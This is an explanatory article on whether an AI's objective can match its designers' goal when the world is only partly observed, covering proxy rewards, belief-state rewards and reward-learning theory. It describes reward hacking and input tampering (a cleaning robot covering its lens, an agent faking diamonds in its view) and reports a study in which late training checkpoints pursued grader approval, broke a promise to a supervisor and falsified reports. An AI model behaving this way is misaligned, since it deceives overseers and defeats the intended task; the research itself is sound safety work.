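# Can an AI's objective match the intended goal in every situation and use only what can be observed?

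## What would it mean for an AI's objective to match the intended goal?

An AI system's objective is the formal criterion used to score its behaviour, either during training or when it plans its actions. Designers choose it to stand in for an intended goal, which is what they want to be true of the world, whether or not anyone can check it. The two can differ because a computer has to calculate the objective from available signals, such as sensor readings, test results or people's ratings, while the goal concerns the world itself. To match the goal fully, an objective would have to agree with it in every situation, including those nobody foresaw, and still be computable from what the machine observes. AI safety researchers have worked on versions of this problem since about 2011.

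*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a robot that keeps an office clean. The state is everything about the office at one moment that matters to the goal or to what happens next, such as where the coffee stains are, whether the lights are on and whose phone is on the floor. The robot has one camera, and its observation is the picture it gets from the camera at one moment. A stain under a desk is part of the state but doesn't appear in any observation until someone moves the desk. The history is the full sequence of the robot's observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that determines the robot's next action after each history.

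A reward function is an objective that assigns a number to each step or to each course of events. The true reward is the reward function that would express the designers' goal exactly. For this robot, it might count the messes that are really gone. Nobody can determine that count from the camera images, so the designers instead use a proxy, a reward function that a machine can compute. An obvious proxy deducts a point for every mess in the picture. But as Amodei and colleagues point out, a robot that earns reward for not seeing messes might simply close its eyes. This is an example of input tampering, which means changing how observations relate to the world so that the objective scores a false picture.

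### Three strengths of match

In this example with invented figures, the office has ten messes in the morning and the robot has three possible policies: clean the whole room, pick up only the large litter, or hang a cloth over its lens and stand still. The true reward is the number of messes gone by evening. The camera score is ten minus the average number of messes in view during the day.

| Policy | True reward | True reward doubled, plus 1 | Camera score, plus 5 for a full bin | Camera score alone |
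|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole room | 10 | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| Pick up large litter only | 6 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Cover the lens | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In the strictest kind of match, the AI's objective gives each course of events the same score as the true reward does. None of the three alternative objectives achieves this, but for most purposes an exact match is unnecessary. For example, doubling the true reward and adding a point changes the scores but not the ranking of policies, so anyone choosing between policies would make the same choice. The exact scores matter only when someone weighs them against something outside the objective, such as the robot's electricity bill.

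A weaker match is the same ranking of all policies, including policies that involve chance, which the table doesn't show. Suppose an objective scores cleaning the room 10, picking up litter 1 and covering the lens 0. These three are in the right order. But a robot that tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to clean the room or cover the lens earns an average true reward of 5, which is less than the 6 it would earn by picking up litter. The objective scores the coin-tossing policy 5 and picking up litter 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. To rank every policy correctly, an objective has to get the relative distances between outcomes right as well as their order.

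The camera score with a bonus for a full bin achieves only the weakest match, which is having the same best policy as the true reward. Cleaning the room scores highest, with 13 points, so a robot that optimised perfectly would clean. But covering the lens scores higher than picking up litter. If the mop breaks and a full clean becomes impossible, the robot scores highest by covering the lens, and it forgoes six messes' worth of true reward. Researchers call this shortfall regret, meaning how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would have. Without the bonus, the camera score fails even the weakest test, because covering the lens scores highest.

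Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, supply the definitions behind this. Each step earns a reward R that may depend on the state before it, the action and the state after it. The return of a course of events is the sum

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value J of a policy is its average return over everything that might happen when the robot follows it. Two reward functions give the same scores if G agrees on every course of events. They give the same ranking if J puts every pair of policies in the same order, and they share a best policy if the same policies maximise J. Someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy, Skalse and colleagues observe, needs no more than a reward function with the same optimal policies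 as the true one. The implication runs one way only: as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reward functions that rank all policies alike also share their best policies, while reward functions with the same best policies may rank the rest differently.

A reward function can differ from the true one and still rank every policy correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in a fixed environment whose state the agent can see, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

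- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. A designer might use it to nudge the robot towards the messy kitchen. Summed over a whole course of events, the additions cancel and leave only −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.
- **Redistribution** moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average for that action constant. If scrubbing lifts a stain half the time, one point for each success and half a point for each attempt come to the same thing on average.

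A match that relies on redistribution can fail when the situation changes. If the robot moves to a building with older carpets, where scrubbing succeeds one time in ten, half a point per attempt is five times too high. The two reward functions that agreed in the first building now disagree, though neither has changed. Matches that rely on scaling or shaping still hold because they do not depend on the odds of success.

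The available actions matter in the same way. The camera score with its bin bonus ranked the right policy highest of three. But if we add a fourth policy, in which the robot covers its lens and then fills the bin with clean paper, it scores 15, while honest cleaning scores 13. So whether an objective matches a goal depends on the environment and the set of possible actions, and "every situation" has to cover both.

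### What an objective may take as input

An observable objective is one whose value can be computed from observations and actions alone. A designer can still choose among many inputs for it, and much of the disagreement about whether a match is possible comes from people assuming different inputs.

The most restrictive choice is an objective that depends only on the current observation, so it takes one picture and returns one number. A black picture might mean that it is night, that a cloth is covering the lens, or that the robot has parked against a dark wall, and the objective has to give all three the same score.

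An objective over the whole history can distinguish these cases. If the robot moved its arm towards the lens just before the picture went black, the history includes that movement, and the objective can withhold reward for it. The drawback is complexity. Amodei and colleagues mention that, in their setting, a reward over actions and observations equivalent to the true objective always exists but is often prohibitively hard to use.

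A third possible input is the belief state, meaning the probabilities that a given model assigns to the possible states in light of the history. Say the model put the chance of a stain by the door at 90 per cent before the cloth went up. A black picture is no evidence that the stain has gone, so the figure stays at 90 per cent, and an objective that scores the expected number of messes gives the robot nothing for its trick. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wrote down an objective of this type:

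u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

Here h is the history, q is the model of the environment that best explains it, and z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states. The score of a history is the average score of all such sequences, weighted by their probability. The belief state is computed from the history, so it contains no information that the history lacks. But it also relies on the model, so if the model is wrong about carpets or cloths, the score is wrong too.

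Finally, an objective can use the result of an experiment or inspection, such as someone lifting the rug or the robot driving round to look behind the cabinet. Unlike the other three, this adds evidence that would otherwise never have entered the history, and it takes time. Designers would like to know how happy the user would be after, as Amodei and colleagues put it, "a few hours looking at the result in detail". That would take too long for every training example, so they settle for whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible. One remedy in the same paper is to reveal the detailed verdict on a small fraction of occasions and let the robot learn which easily observed signals predict it. A robot trained this way would have a reason not to sweep dirt under the rug, since the user's pleased reaction would then no longer predict the detailed verdict.

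An inspection still ends in an observation, though. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses a system whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. A printed photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera gives the same picture as a real one until somebody moves the camera. But a system that could feed itself a complete virtual reality would get the right picture from every angle, so moving the camera would not show whether the sandwich was real.

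### Where the question came from

The problem first took this form in theoretical work on very capable reinforcement learners, agents that act to maximise a reward they receive. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that such an agent will often act against people's goals, because its own goal is to maximise expected reward and people have other goals. He proposed instead building "value learners", which start out not knowing their utility function, the function that scores how good things are, and learn it from what their designers have told them to treat as evidence.

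Hibbard was responding to Dewey and to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. Ring and Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and had argued that most kinds of agent would use it. Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from that model. He drew the idea from his own reasoning about his dogs. He could not see or hear them, so he judged their happiness from his belief that they were resting in the kitchen. He supported the proposal with two worked examples but gave no general proof. He also conceded that it needs prior assumptions about the environment, because the designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned the model in which it must find those things.

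Two research agendas brought the question into machine learning in 2016. Taylor and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished goals about sensory data from goals about the environment, and attributed the whole problem of AI systems gaming their rewards to a failure to specify goals about the environment. They thought Dewey and Hibbard had a good general framework that lacked its hardest parts: how to represent a state of the world, which utility functions to consider plausible at the outset, and how observations bear on them. Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, listed "partially observed goals" among the causes of reward hacking, their term for achieving high scores in ways that defeat the designer's intent. They expected the problem to grow as systems became more capable.

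### Whether a trained system pursues its reward

So far we have assumed that the system pursues its objective. Hibbard's agents do this by construction, because at every step they calculate which action has the highest expected utility and take it. Engineers instead build most current systems by training a neural network, using reward as a signal to adjust it. When the robot picks up a cup and a high reward follows, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that located the cup and closed the gripper. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it.

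Some alignment researchers conclude that it is a mistake to read a reward function as a statement of the trained system's goal. Training selects for high reward, but this doesn't show that the system's goal is reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever went along with high reward, such as tidy floors. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproductive success but produced people who mostly want other things. On this view, designers should ask what kind of system a given reward will produce instead of searching for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and a flawed reward might produce a decent system.

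This account of the mechanism is right, but it leaves open what trained systems actually come to pursue. Language models are a harder case than cleaning robots because, before reinforcement learning begins, they have already absorbed a great deal of text about rewards and graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026 by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test to distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval from one that pursues the developer's intention. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

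They did this by training the model further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as though some claim were true. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is how much more often the first copy writes in the style that it associates with the grader:

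grader gap = rate(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − rate(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f)

where f is the style in question. The conflict between the two authorities is essential. In preliminary experiments that gave the model only one authority's preference, it inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, and its behaviour no longer revealed whom it was trying to please.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The team trained 36 variants of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairings of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities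 changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some evaluations but uncertain on others.

Coding style is harmless, so the team also set honesty against finishing the task. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then cannot complete its assignment without it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion and leadership wants honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned the reverse. The early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model can benefit from falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. In a separate comparison on one coding style, Højmark and colleagues found an average grader gap of 33 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version that other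 researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run of one model. Højmark and colleagues also cannot exclude that some quirk of the synthetic documents favours one authority. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that reward only shapes a system and never becomes something it aims at. They also don't show that reward automatically becomes the goal, because the early checkpoint had been through reinforcement learning too and responded only weakly. The extent to which a system adopts reward as a goal seems to depend on its training. *Physics of RL* supports this with a mathematical toy model in which more varied training tasks make reward-seeking reasoning more likely to prevail over habits that happen to score well.

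Matching the intended goal therefore requires both a correct objective and a system that adopts it. Designers can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, a game-playing agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right and ignore the coin. The late o3 checkpoint illustrates the opposite case, in which a system follows its objective closely, including the objective's mistakes. If more reinforcement learning makes systems follow their objectives more closely, errors in those objectives will matter more than they did when systems only loosely pursued what their designers rewarded.

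## Can a reward computed from observations be equivalent to the intended goal?

A reward computed from observations can be equivalent to the intended goal if someone has a correct model of the environment. For any true reward that depends on the state, there is a reward on the robot's history that gives every policy the same average score. A reward on the current observation alone is equivalent only in special cases. The history-based reward is usually too complicated to write down, and it stops being equivalent when the model is wrong.

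### Rewards on the current observation

Let O(s) be the picture that the camera takes when the office is in state s. Let R(s) be the true reward for that state, and let R̂(o) be the reward that a computer assigns to picture o. The designers want R̂(O(s)) to equal R(s) in every state. Now suppose that two states, s₁ and s₂, produce the same picture. Then

R(s₁) = R̂(O(s₁)) = R̂(O(s₂)) = R(s₂)

so the two states must be equally good. Conversely, if look-alike states are always equally good, the designers can give each picture the value that its states share, and the match is exact. A reward on the current observation can therefore equal the true reward if and only if all states that look alike are equally good. An office with a cupboard already fails this test, because a mess inside the cupboard makes the office worse and leaves the picture unchanged.

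A sensor that makes random mistakes is less of a problem than a sensor with a blind spot. Suppose a dirt detector reports "clean" 90 per cent of the time when the floor is clean and 20 per cent of the time when it is dirty. If the designers set the reward to 1 for a "clean" report and 0 for a "dirty" one, a clean floor earns 0.9 on average and a dirty floor earns 0.2. They can correct for the errors by changing the rewards to 8/7 and −2/7, which makes the averages exactly 1 and 0, although the reward on any single occasion is still wrong. No such correction works for the cupboard, because its clean and dirty states produce the same reports equally often. The correction also fails for the floor once the robot can put tape over the detector.

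Alex Turner's blog post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) describes a better reward function than anyone could build. The function takes an image from the AI's camera and returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give after considering the image at length. Even this function isn't equivalent to the intended goal, because different states of the world can produce the same image. An image of people dying, for example, might be real or a perfect fake. Turner has since withdrawn the post because it treats rewards as specifying a trained system's goals, but the point about images doesn't depend on that assumption.

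The designers might not require equality and ask only that the best policy under their reward be a good one. Turner says that whether it is depends on what the AI can do. A comment under the post gives the example of a robot that is meant to gather all the blue blocks in a room and is rewarded for blue in its field of view. The reward works well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint. To judge such a reward, the designers have to know every way the robot could produce a series of favourable pictures, so inspecting the reward isn't enough. There may also be no reward on single pictures for which the intended behaviour is best.

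Turner limits the argument in several ways. It extends to rewards based on the last few observations, unless that number becomes very large, but not to methods that grade whole sequences of observations. It probably weakens when the observations are rich. It fails when the AI sees the full state, because then there is always a reward whose only optimal policy is the desired one, at least in finite, deterministic environments. The designers still have to find that reward. If they reward blue pixels, a robot that sees the full state will still use the paint to produce them.

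### Rewards on the whole history

An agent with memory can distinguish states that look identical in a single observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the example of a corridor with four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts in one of those three, each with equal probability, and tries to step east. It goes east nine times in ten and west otherwise, but stays put if a wall is in the way. If it doesn't see the goal after one try, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 10, 45 and 45 per cent. If it still doesn't see the goal after a second try, they are 10, 16 and 74 per cent, so the robot can be fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though it has seen the same thing throughout.

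These probabilities are the belief state, which I will write as b. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum over the possible earlier states s gives the probability of each current state after the action, before the new observation is used. The factor before the sum gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. A correct belief state contains all the information that the history provides about the current state.

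The observable reward for a history h is the average true reward over the belief state:

R̂(h) = E[R(s) | h] = Σ P(s | h) · R(s)

To see that every policy keeps its expected value, fix a policy π and a time step. Let P(h | π) be the probability that the history at that step is h. The average observable reward at that step is

Σₕ P(h | π) · R̂(h) = Σₕ P(h | π) · Σₛ P(s | h) · R(s) = Σₛ P(s | π) · R(s)

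and the last expression is the average true reward at the same step. Averaging within each history and then across histories gives the same result as averaging over everything at once. Since this holds at every step, it also holds for the discounted sum, so J is the same under both rewards. If actions have costs, R(s, a) takes the place of R(s) and the argument is unchanged.

The proof relies on P(s | h) being the same for all policies. Otherwise the designers would need a different R̂ for each policy and couldn't use one R̂ to compare policies. P(s | h) is the same because the policy chooses actions based only on the history, which already lists those actions. The probability of a state sequence and a history occurring together is the product of a factor that comes from the environment and the probability that the policy picks the listed actions. The second factor is the same for every state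 sequence, so it cancels when we divide by the total probability of the history.

The robot and the computer that scores it must therefore have the same information. Suppose the robot has a dirt sensor in one wheel whose readings never reach the computer. One policy covers the lens only when the sensor reads "clean", and another covers it only when the sensor reads "dirty". Both leave the same record, a covered lens and a black picture, but the floor is clean in the first case and dirty in the second, so no single value of R̂ is right for both. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) mentions a related requirement that the history include past rewards if the learner receives them as it goes along, since they may carry information about the hidden state.

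R̂ achieves two of the three strengths of match. It ranks all policies as the intended goal does and has the same best policy, but it doesn't score each course of events correctly. If the robot's belief state gives a 60 per cent chance that the floor is clean, the robot receives 0.6 whether the floor is clean or not. Neither looking nor looking away can by itself raise the robot's average score. For example, if the patch in doubt is under a rug, lifting the rug changes the chance to 100 per cent in six cases out of ten and to zero in the other four, so the average stays at 60 per cent. The robot gains from looking only if it cleans better afterwards.

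Amodei and colleagues considered this equivalent reward too hard to use in most cases because it often involves "complicated long-term dependencies". A cloth put over the lens on Monday changes the reward for Friday's black pictures, so the computer has to keep track of the cloth all week. The number of possible histories also grows quickly. With two observations and three actions, there are six combinations at each step and about 60 million histories after ten steps. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes the same growth for policies, whose size can be exponential in the number of steps if they depend on the history.

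The belief state summarises all of this in a list of fixed length, but the list may be very long. An office with 20 places that can each be clean or dirty has more than a million states, and the belief state needs a probability for each one. If the state varies continuously, the belief state is in general infinite-dimensional, according to *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*. It is manageable in some special cases, such as when everything is linear and the noise follows a bell curve, where a mean and a covariance are enough. Finding the best policy over belief states is a further problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues call very difficult in general.

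The formula also takes R(s) as given, so the designers must be able to score every possible state of the office, including states they have never thought about. Averaging over a belief state makes up for not seeing the state, but it doesn't help if the designers wouldn't know how to score the state when they saw it.

### A worked example

Suppose an office starts with one mess on the floor, and a clean floor at the end is worth 1 point. The robot acts once and then takes a picture. Scrubbing subtracts 0.2 points and cleans the floor 90 per cent of the time. Covering the lens subtracts 0.05 points and cleans nothing. Using a solvent subtracts 0.1 points and cleans the floor 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the solvent leaves the mess and fogs the lens, so the picture shows no mess either way.

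| Action | True value | Reward for "no mess seen" | History reward, correct model | History reward, model without fogging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrub | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cover the lens | −0.05 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Use the solvent | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

If we ignore the solvent, scrubbing earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 on average under the reward for seeing no mess. Covering the lens earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the robot covers the lens. Covering the lens leaves the chance of a clean floor at zero, so under the history reward it earns 0 − 0.05 = −0.05, which is its true value.

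The designers can't fix the simpler reward by choosing different numbers for the two pictures. Suppose the reward is x for a picture without a mess and y for a picture with one. Scrubbing beats covering the lens only if 0.9x + 0.1y − 0.2 is greater than x − 0.05, so y must exceed x by more than 1.5. But if the reward for a picture with a mess is that much higher, the robot does best by doing nothing. So no reward based only on the final picture makes scrubbing the best of the three actions, which is the situation Turner was worried about. The designers could add an extra penalty for covering the lens, but then the reward would depend on the action as well as the picture, and they would have to think of every other way the robot could blind the camera.

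The designers might miss that the solvent fogs the lens. If their model includes the fogging, the history reward scores the solvent correctly. A picture that shows no mess is then no evidence about the floor, so the chance that the floor is clean stays at 30 per cent, and the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.20. If their model leaves out the fogging, the same picture counts as proof that the floor is clean. The robot then receives 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 each time it uses the solvent, although the true average is 0.20. The history reward therefore ranks the solvent above scrubbing, and a robot that follows it has a regret of 0.50.

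Whether a robot falls into this trap depends on how it chooses its actions. A robot that plans with the designers' model expects the solvent to work 30 per cent of the time, so it predicts a score of 0.20 for using it and scrubs instead. A robot that learns by trial and error finds that the solvent always earns 0.90 and keeps using it. Updating the model from experience may not protect the planner for long. The model predicts a visible mess after 70 per cent of solvent uses, but none ever appears, so the model needs to change. The pictures would look the same whether the solvent always worked or fogged the lens, so the planner could wrongly conclude that it always works.

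The equivalence therefore holds only if the agent's model of the world is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that their reward on belief states looks strange, since the agent seems to earn reward for "merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the belief state comes from a correct model, so its probabilities are the true ones. That assumption is reasonable for a planning problem with a given model, but it is harder to justify for a robot in an office that nobody has fully described, where the equivalence depends mostly on it.

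*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, for rich enough sets of policies, a model must put some worse policy ahead of a better one unless it ranks every policy correctly or rates them all as equal. One such set is all policies that choose actions from the current state, possibly at random. So a model that misses the differences between some policies, but not all, must also rank some pair in the wrong order. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best.

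Some of these reversals are too small to matter. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and 1 and every probability distribution in the model is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Then over about ten steps, one policy can't beat another by more than roughly 0.1 in the model while losing to it by more than roughly 0.1 in the true environment. Over a hundred steps, this limit rises to roughly 10, because it grows with the square of the number of steps. The theorems cover finite environments whose state the agent can see. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves hidden states to future work, although it notes that any problem with hidden states can be rewritten with belief states as the states.

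### Input tampering and rewards that spell out the policy

Covering the lens and fogging it are both input tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the observations and the task-relevant features of the state outside the range that the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes how its observations relate to the room, but the change is within that range. When a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer shows whether the room is clean, so this is tampering.

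In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid and should bring only the diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Two special tiles let it tamper with what it sees. Each visit to the first adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in view, and each visit to the second adds a fake rock. The fakes stay fixed in the agent's view as it moves, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The grid contains only one real diamond, but the view has room for four fake ones. The agent therefore gets the most reward by visiting the first special tile until its view is full of diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

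Everitt and colleagues conclude from this, in their Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. An instrumental goal here is something the agent can bring about that increases the reward it observes. They say "may" because they reason from diagrams of what can causally affect what, which can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. The incentive is weaker when the agent and the reward function share the same observations, because an agent that covers a shared camera can no longer see where it is going, whereas it can cover a camera used only by the reward function and still navigate.

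According to Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a reward function on histories that avoids the tampering problem. A history includes every observation and action, so the function can give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, then walking right, then stopping. If the agent visited a special tile, it would depart from this sequence and get no further reward.

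Everitt and colleagues point out that such a reward is of little practical use, because whoever writes it must already know the right actions and could more easily program the agent to take them. In the office, it would mean rewarding the robot for scrubbing the mess in a prescribed way. If the mop broke, this reward would give the robot no reason to prefer picking up litter to covering the lens, because both depart from the prescribed policy. Designers want a reward that depends on whether the task is finished and leaves the agent to find a good way to do it. Even the condition in Claim 7 isn't always met. When the environment involves chance or is unknown, a policy can perform the task reliably only if the observations reveal something about the features that matter.

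Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), prove a similar result for agents that see the full state: any deterministic rule that assigns an action to each state is optimal under some reward. They consider this too weak a standard. In complex environments, training almost never finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds. Unlike Claim 7's reward, the average over the belief state, R̂(h), meets this stronger standard, but it requires a correct model and a true reward for every state.

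### Goals that no per-step reward expresses

All of this assumes that the intended goal can be written as a true reward R(s), with one number per step, added up over all the steps. Some goals can't be written this way even when nothing is hidden. For example, suppose a robot cleans the kitchen and then the bathroom, using a red or blue cloth in each. For hygiene, it must not use the same cloth in both, so red then blue and blue then red are permitted, while red twice and blue twice are forbidden. The two permitted schedules together contain the same four steps as the two forbidden ones, so the combined reward of each pair is the same. No choice of R(s) can therefore give both permitted schedules a higher total than both forbidden ones.

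*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a general theorem of this kind, which Abel and others proved in 2021. In any finite environment, there is at least one way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no per-step reward expresses. Some of these divisions are odd because they depend on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches, but the one in the cloth example doesn't depend on this.

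Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a per-step reward can express. The hypothesis is Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. The paper describes a goal as preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and starts from four standard axioms about rational preference. The preferences must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. If someone prefers A to B, they must also prefer a gamble that gives A to the same gamble with B in its place. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

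Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function u, a score for each complete history whose average ranks all gambles correctly. This is already enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for a new step t after history h is the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When these rewards are added up, everything cancels except the final utility minus the utility of the empty history, which is the same for all policies. But computing this reward can require a complete memory of the past. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Putting the same step t in front of two possible continuations must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a per-step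 reward r for which

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The cloth rule breaks the fifth axiom because the better continuation is always the colour, red or blue, that didn't come first. The designers can fix this by adding the first cloth's colour to the state.

The theorem establishes less about hidden states than it may seem to. Its basic form covers preferences about the agent's own observations and actions. It therefore assumes that two worlds that produce the same history are equally good, which is the look-alike condition applied to whole histories. Bowling and colleagues also give a version in which the preferences belong to a designer who may see more than the agent. If the designer sees the full state, this version yields a true reward, and averaging over the belief state makes it observable. If the designer has only a camera, the resulting reward exactly matches preferences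 about camera recordings.

One kind of goal that Skalse and Abate study has several objectives, such as keeping two floors clean and judging the result by the dirtier one. Suppose one policy removes ten messes upstairs and none downstairs, and another does the reverse. Judged by the worse floor, each scores 0. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between them removes five messes per floor on average, so it scores 5 if the designers apply their rule to the averages. But under any single reward, the coin-tossing robot's value is the average of the other two, so it can't beat both. Skalse and Abate prove that one per-step reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighting of the objectives. This excludes putting safety first and using speed to break ties, and maximising one quantity subject to a minimum for another. Adding memory to the state doesn't help here, because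 these rules violate the four basic axioms.

Another case is aversion to risk, where designers may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second has the higher average. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no per-step reward can do the same when the discount γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. If two rewards rank all courses of events the same way, one total must be a multiple of the other plus a constant, so it can't be a curved function of the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and a per-step reward doesn't depend on that. If the total is not discounted, adding a running total to the state solves the problem.

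Instructions can also concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, the designers can list the states from which return is possible and write a suitable reward. But unless the instruction makes no real difference, no single reward expresses it in all environments. This matters for an objective meant to be right in every situation, because locking a door can trap the agent in a room that was safe before, even if nothing else about the room changes.

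Hidden states don't make these limits worse. Averaging each reward over the belief state preserves its expected value, so designers with several objectives can compute an observable version of each and apply their rule to the results. If they care about risk, they must apply the curved function before averaging. Suppose they score the square root of the number of messes removed, and a method that leaves the lens covered removes nine messes or none with equal probability. Its correct score is the average of 3 and 0, which is 1.5. A method that always removes four messes scores 2, so it is better. But if the designers average the messes first and then take the square root, the risky method scores √4.5, or about 2.12, and wrongly ranks higher.

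## What can a system learn about a goal it cannot directly observe?

A system can learn about a goal it cannot observe if the goal affects something it can observe and its designers know enough about the connection. The reward on histories averages a true reward R(s) that the designers have already written down. If they can't write it down, the system has to learn it from evidence, such as a reward signal, people's ratings or people's behaviour, which may be misleading. If the designers assume nothing about how the evidence might be misleading, the system can't learn the goal. Modest assumptions are often enough, but the designers can't get them from the evidence.

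### Reward signals that may be wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum. In their model, the agent sees the state but not its true reward. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

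R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

Where the sensor works, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every reward into 1. The agent doesn't know R or C, only the class of worlds it might be in, each with its own R and C. The measure of a policy is its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across these worlds.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class contains every possible R and every possible C, no policy's worst-case regret is less than half the highest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − R(s) and the corruption function is C⁻ₛ(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

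C⁻ₛ(1 − R(s)) = Cₛ(R(s)) = R̂(s)

which is the same as in the original world. The agent sees the same states and the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way in both.

Suppose the agent acts for t steps and earns an average total of G in the original world. Every true reward r becomes 1 − r in the mirror world, so there it earns t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The policy that earns m there is the best policy in the mirror world, where it earns t − m. The agent's regret is therefore

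- M − G in the original world, and
- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.

These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original world. If we pick the original world to maximize M − m, we get the theorem.

For example, suppose the robot can stand only in the shower or the kitchen, and its sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.5 in the kitchen. The true values might be 1 for the shower and 0 for the kitchen, or the other way round. A robot that always stands in the shower has no regret in the first case and the maximum regret in the second. A robot that divides its time equally has half the maximum regret in both cases, and no robot can guarantee less regret than that.

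The theorem depends on the mirror world being possible. If the designers know that the kitchen reading is accurate, they can exclude every world in which it is wrong, and the proof no longer works. The theorem also covers only the worst case. A robot that assigns a low probability to the mirror world may do well on average if that probability is correct, but it can't have learned the probability from its observations, because both worlds produce the same observations.

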